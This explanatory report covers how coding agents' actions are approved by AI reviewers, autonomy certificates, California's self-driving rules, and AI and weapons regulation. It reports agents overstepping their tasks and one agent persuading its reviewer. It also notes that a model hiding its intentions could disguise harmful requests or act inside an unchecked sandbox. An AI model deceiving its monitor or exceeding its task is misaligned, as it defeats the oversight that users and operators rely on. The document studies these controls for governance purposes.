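Developers of coding agents have increasingly handed approvals to a second model. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. OpenAI made the same change for its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Codex takes 9,280 of them inside a sandbox without review. The AI reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three.

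AI reviewers seem good at recognizing dangerous commands. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the commands planted in its study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic called this "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

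AI reviewers are much weaker on questions of judgment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Under strict scoring, three AI reviewers each raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers mostly commented on problems like formatting and broken references, while people noticed what was missing, untrue or unnecessary. An AI reviewer might therefore stop the accounts agent from deleting the archive, but approve a well-formed credit note for a customer who doesn't deserve one.

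Having an AI choose which actions a person reviews doesn't fix the person's judgment either. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped the task. Users approved those seven 46% of the time.

An agent may also try to talk its reviewer into a bad decision. To prevent this, Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their own reviewer doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

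Replacing the human reviewer with an AI makes the agent more autonomous, even if it also makes the agent safer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox and its limits stay the same. But in the illustration above, the agent stops for a person about once every 3,300 actions with the AI reviewer, when it would have stopped about once every 14 under manual approval. Safin and Balta also count replacing a human handler with a sub-agent as an increase in autonomy. Only a definition like Feng and colleagues', which accepts another AI as the user, would leave the main agent's autonomy unchanged.

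The AI reviewer is best understood as a runtime monitor that uses judgment. It restricts which actions take effect, so it limits access more than autonomy. But for users who had already switched off all approvals, adding an AI reviewer slightly lowers the agent's autonomy, because a few blocked actions now reach a person who previously saw none.

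## Certificates, standards and laws

The accounts company can watch its own agent and decide which actions the clerk approves. Its customers, and other companies whose agents deal with this one, can't see any of that, so they have to rely on someone else's assurance about how much the agent does on its own.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body provide this assurance. Their "autonomy certificate" is a digital document that sets the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company. The procedure has four steps:

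1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case".
2. The issuer runs its own tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case claims.
3. If it does, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the issuer asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

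An autonomy case is modeled on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case has to prove only that the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher. Developers could then use it in a safety case, for example by arguing that an L3 agent is safe for a high-stakes job because it will consult its user before acting. Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help people combine agents from different developers. A team of L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it.

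Testing alone can't easily prove that an agent's autonomy is no higher than its certified level. If an L3 agent consults its user properly in 300 test tasks out of 300, the certificate's issuer can be about 95% confident that it fails to do so in less than 1% of similar tasks. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could still skip nearly ten consultations a day. An argument from the agent's design is stronger. If software outside the model holds every credit note until the clerk approves it, the issuer mainly has to check that software and make sure the agent has no other way to issue credit.

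### How an agent can exceed its certified level

A change to the agent's specifications or its environment can void the certificate. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though the issuer could speed up the review of a minor update. Suppose the accounts agent has an L3 certificate because it consults the clerk about each customer. Three kinds of change could raise its level:

| Change | Effect | Does it void the certificate? |
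|---|---|---|
| The company adds a script tool | The agent settles all 40 invoices in one call, after one consultation | Yes, because tools are part of the specifications |
| The developer adds "contact the clerk only if you are stuck" to the prompt | The agent behaves like an L4 agent | Yes, because prompts are part of the specifications |
| The clerk switches on automatic approval | Nobody reviews the agent's work until the end | Unclear, because the proposal doesn't mention user settings |

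The third kind may be the most common. Many experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval, and a coding agent can also gain autonomy more gradually. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how this works in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy reads files freely and asks before it edits them or runs a shell command. Approval to edit lasts for the rest of the session, and approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command. Users can also choose more permissive defaults for low-risk projects. The agent therefore needs fewer approvals the longer someone uses it, although its model, prompt and tools stay the same. (CodeBuddy does ask again if a previously approved command looks suspicious.)

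An issuer could base the certificate on the most permissive settings a user can choose, but then many coding agents would be certified at L5, and the certificate wouldn't show how a particular company uses its agent. The certificate could instead cover one locked configuration and lapse when anybody changes it. That would be more informative but also more work, since a developer who revises the prompt every week would need a new renewal each time. Somebody would also have to detect the changes, and Feng and colleagues don't propose any inspections after the certificate is issued.

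Software can check some certificates automatically. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware compares every action with the credential and blocks anything outside it. This works because the credential limits access, which the hardware can check using the action and a running total, but the hardware couldn't check whether the director had read the payroll before approving it.

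### Vehicle levels in California law

The SAE levels for road vehicles already have legal consequences, so they show how certified levels might work in practice. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 define a vehicle as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5 (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *Order to Adopt*). Companies need special permits for such vehicles and must report on their performance.

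The law classifies a vehicle by what its maker designed it to do, whether or not a person is in the driver's seat. A Waymo robotaxi being tested with a safety driver is legally autonomous, even though the driver monitors it throughout. A Tesla using "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" also has a driver watching the road, but it is a Level 2 vehicle and therefore not autonomous.

This difference matters for Tesla's ride-hailing service in California, which uses human drivers assisted by the software. Electrek (2026) quotes a state regulator as saying that "Tesla is a level two system" and operates under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. Tesla tells its customers much the same, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) explains that Level 2 status exempts the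 company from all the autonomous-vehicle safety reporting required of its competitors Waymo and Zoox.

Tesla has California's entry-level permit for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver. But Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that the company logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. That figure is correct under the legal definition, but it doesn't measure how far Tesla's software drove in California under supervision.

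Level 2 status obliges the driver to monitor the car at all times, but it doesn't establish how well she does so. The developer of an office agent could similarly call it an "assistant", make users responsible for approving its actions, and stay below a legal threshold for autonomy even if most users approve everything without reading it.

The new rules make it harder for a manufacturer to choose its own classification. When the DMV decides whether a vehicle is autonomous, it may consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media coverage. A broad reading of "designed with the goal" might even cover a Level 2 system that its maker is developing into a driverless one.

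### What disengagement reports measured

California also collected a measure of human involvement by requiring companies that tested autonomous vehicles to report "disengagements", times when the vehicle left autonomous mode, for example because the safety driver took over. The last annual figures before the new rules cover more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

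Ranking self-driving car companies by miles driven per disengagement can mislead, because the figure depends partly on when each company tells its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 20 times, or once every 5,000 miles. The second company has the better figure, although the cars may be equally good and its testing is more dangerous. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

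California's DMV has dropped its disengagement reporting requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. Under the new rules, companies report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking and vehicles that become immobilized.

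These measures are probably better for judging safety, though somebody still has to decide whether a failure caused each takeover. But they measure the system's driving capability rather than how often people step in. A regulator of office agents would face the same choice. Publishing how often clerks overruled each company's agent would give companies a reason to discourage clerks from overruling it.

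### Permits that grant autonomy in stages

California's permits resemble autonomy certificates more closely than the SAE levels do. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the requirements, which include a safety case and at least 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its vehicles operate.

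The safety-driver phase limits autonomy, while location restrictions work like access limits. Unlike the issuer of Feng and colleagues' certificates, the DMV keeps collecting data after it grants a permit, and it can restrict or suspend operations.

When a driverless vehicle meets a situation it can't handle, a remote assistant may give it advice or a new goal. Manufacturers therefore have to describe what triggers requests for help and how quickly staff respond. A certificate for an office agent would need similar details, because an L4 agent that asks for help twice a day needs far less staff time than one that asks twice a minute.

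### Current rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The other three documents in the table are guidance: Singapore's framework, a set of principles from an international meeting there in May 2026, and OWASP's list of risks for agents.

| Document | Does it limit autonomy? | Does it limit access? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: people must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems | No | Mostly the provider, then public authorities |
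| Singapore's framework | Recommends set procedures and approval checkpoints | Recommends least privilege | The organization itself |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting | Recommend human decisions at defined points | Recommend least privilege | No designated body |
| OWASP's list | Recommends least agency | Recommends least privilege | No designated body |

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps determine which software the Act covers, but it doesn't refer to a scale, and the Act sets no maximum level of autonomy.

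Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that chases businesses for unpaid invoices probably isn't high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, but Article 14 doesn't specify how to measure autonomy.

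A provider can therefore comply without having anyone approve individual actions. An L5 agent with an off switch would meet the requirement for a way to stop it, though its provider might struggle to show that anyone could override its decisions in time. The Act comes closest to requiring a review point for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

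None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm Garrigues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. For most of the listed uses, providers will assess their own systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities can investigate afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office.

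Singapore's framework is voluntary but separates access from autonomy much more clearly. IMDA calls access an agent's "action-space", which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy depends on how much discretion the agent's instructions allow and how much people are involved. IMDA recommends limiting each separately. To limit autonomy, an organization can make the agent follow a set procedure and require approval for irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions. If no supervisor is reachable, the software should deny the action by default.

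Dayos, a business-software company, applied both kinds of limit to its internal IT requests, in another of IMDA's case studies. It sorted them by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic:

- **About 60% of requests, such as password resets.** The agent handles these without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the solution. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
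- **About 30%, such as failed connections between programs.** The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve.
- **About 10%, such as security changes.** The agent doesn't touch these.

The second group has a limit on autonomy, and the third has a limit on access. The case study reports savings in license fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos put the boundaries in the right places.

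IMDA also advises organizations to audit their reviewers by tracking how often the reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both figures are weaker evidence of careful review than a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

At the meeting in May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government bodies from several countries produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, "least privilege", limits access, and two others, "human oversight" and "interruptibility", limit autonomy. Human oversight means that people make decisions at defined points. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The other seven are traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance and legibility. These mostly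 help people test, secure and understand agents, and an agent could satisfy all seven while working for days without review.

The human-oversight principle allows organizations to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as California's permits do, but the principles set no threshold comparable to California's 50,000 miles.

OWASP (2025) describes its list as practical guidance, based on input from more than 100 security specialists. Its reviewers included people from the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission, but neither body enforces it. The list covers autonomy through least agency, the principle that an agent should have only the minimum autonomy its task needs, and TechRepublic notes that it also includes requirements for human oversight. A company could write both into a supplier contract, which would give it the right to check that the supplier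 complies. The two would still have to agree on how much autonomy is the minimum for the task.

### Autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target, which resembles approving an agent's plan and then letting it run. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, so the department checks its own compliance.

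Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on a treaty. According to The Science Diplomat, they agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.
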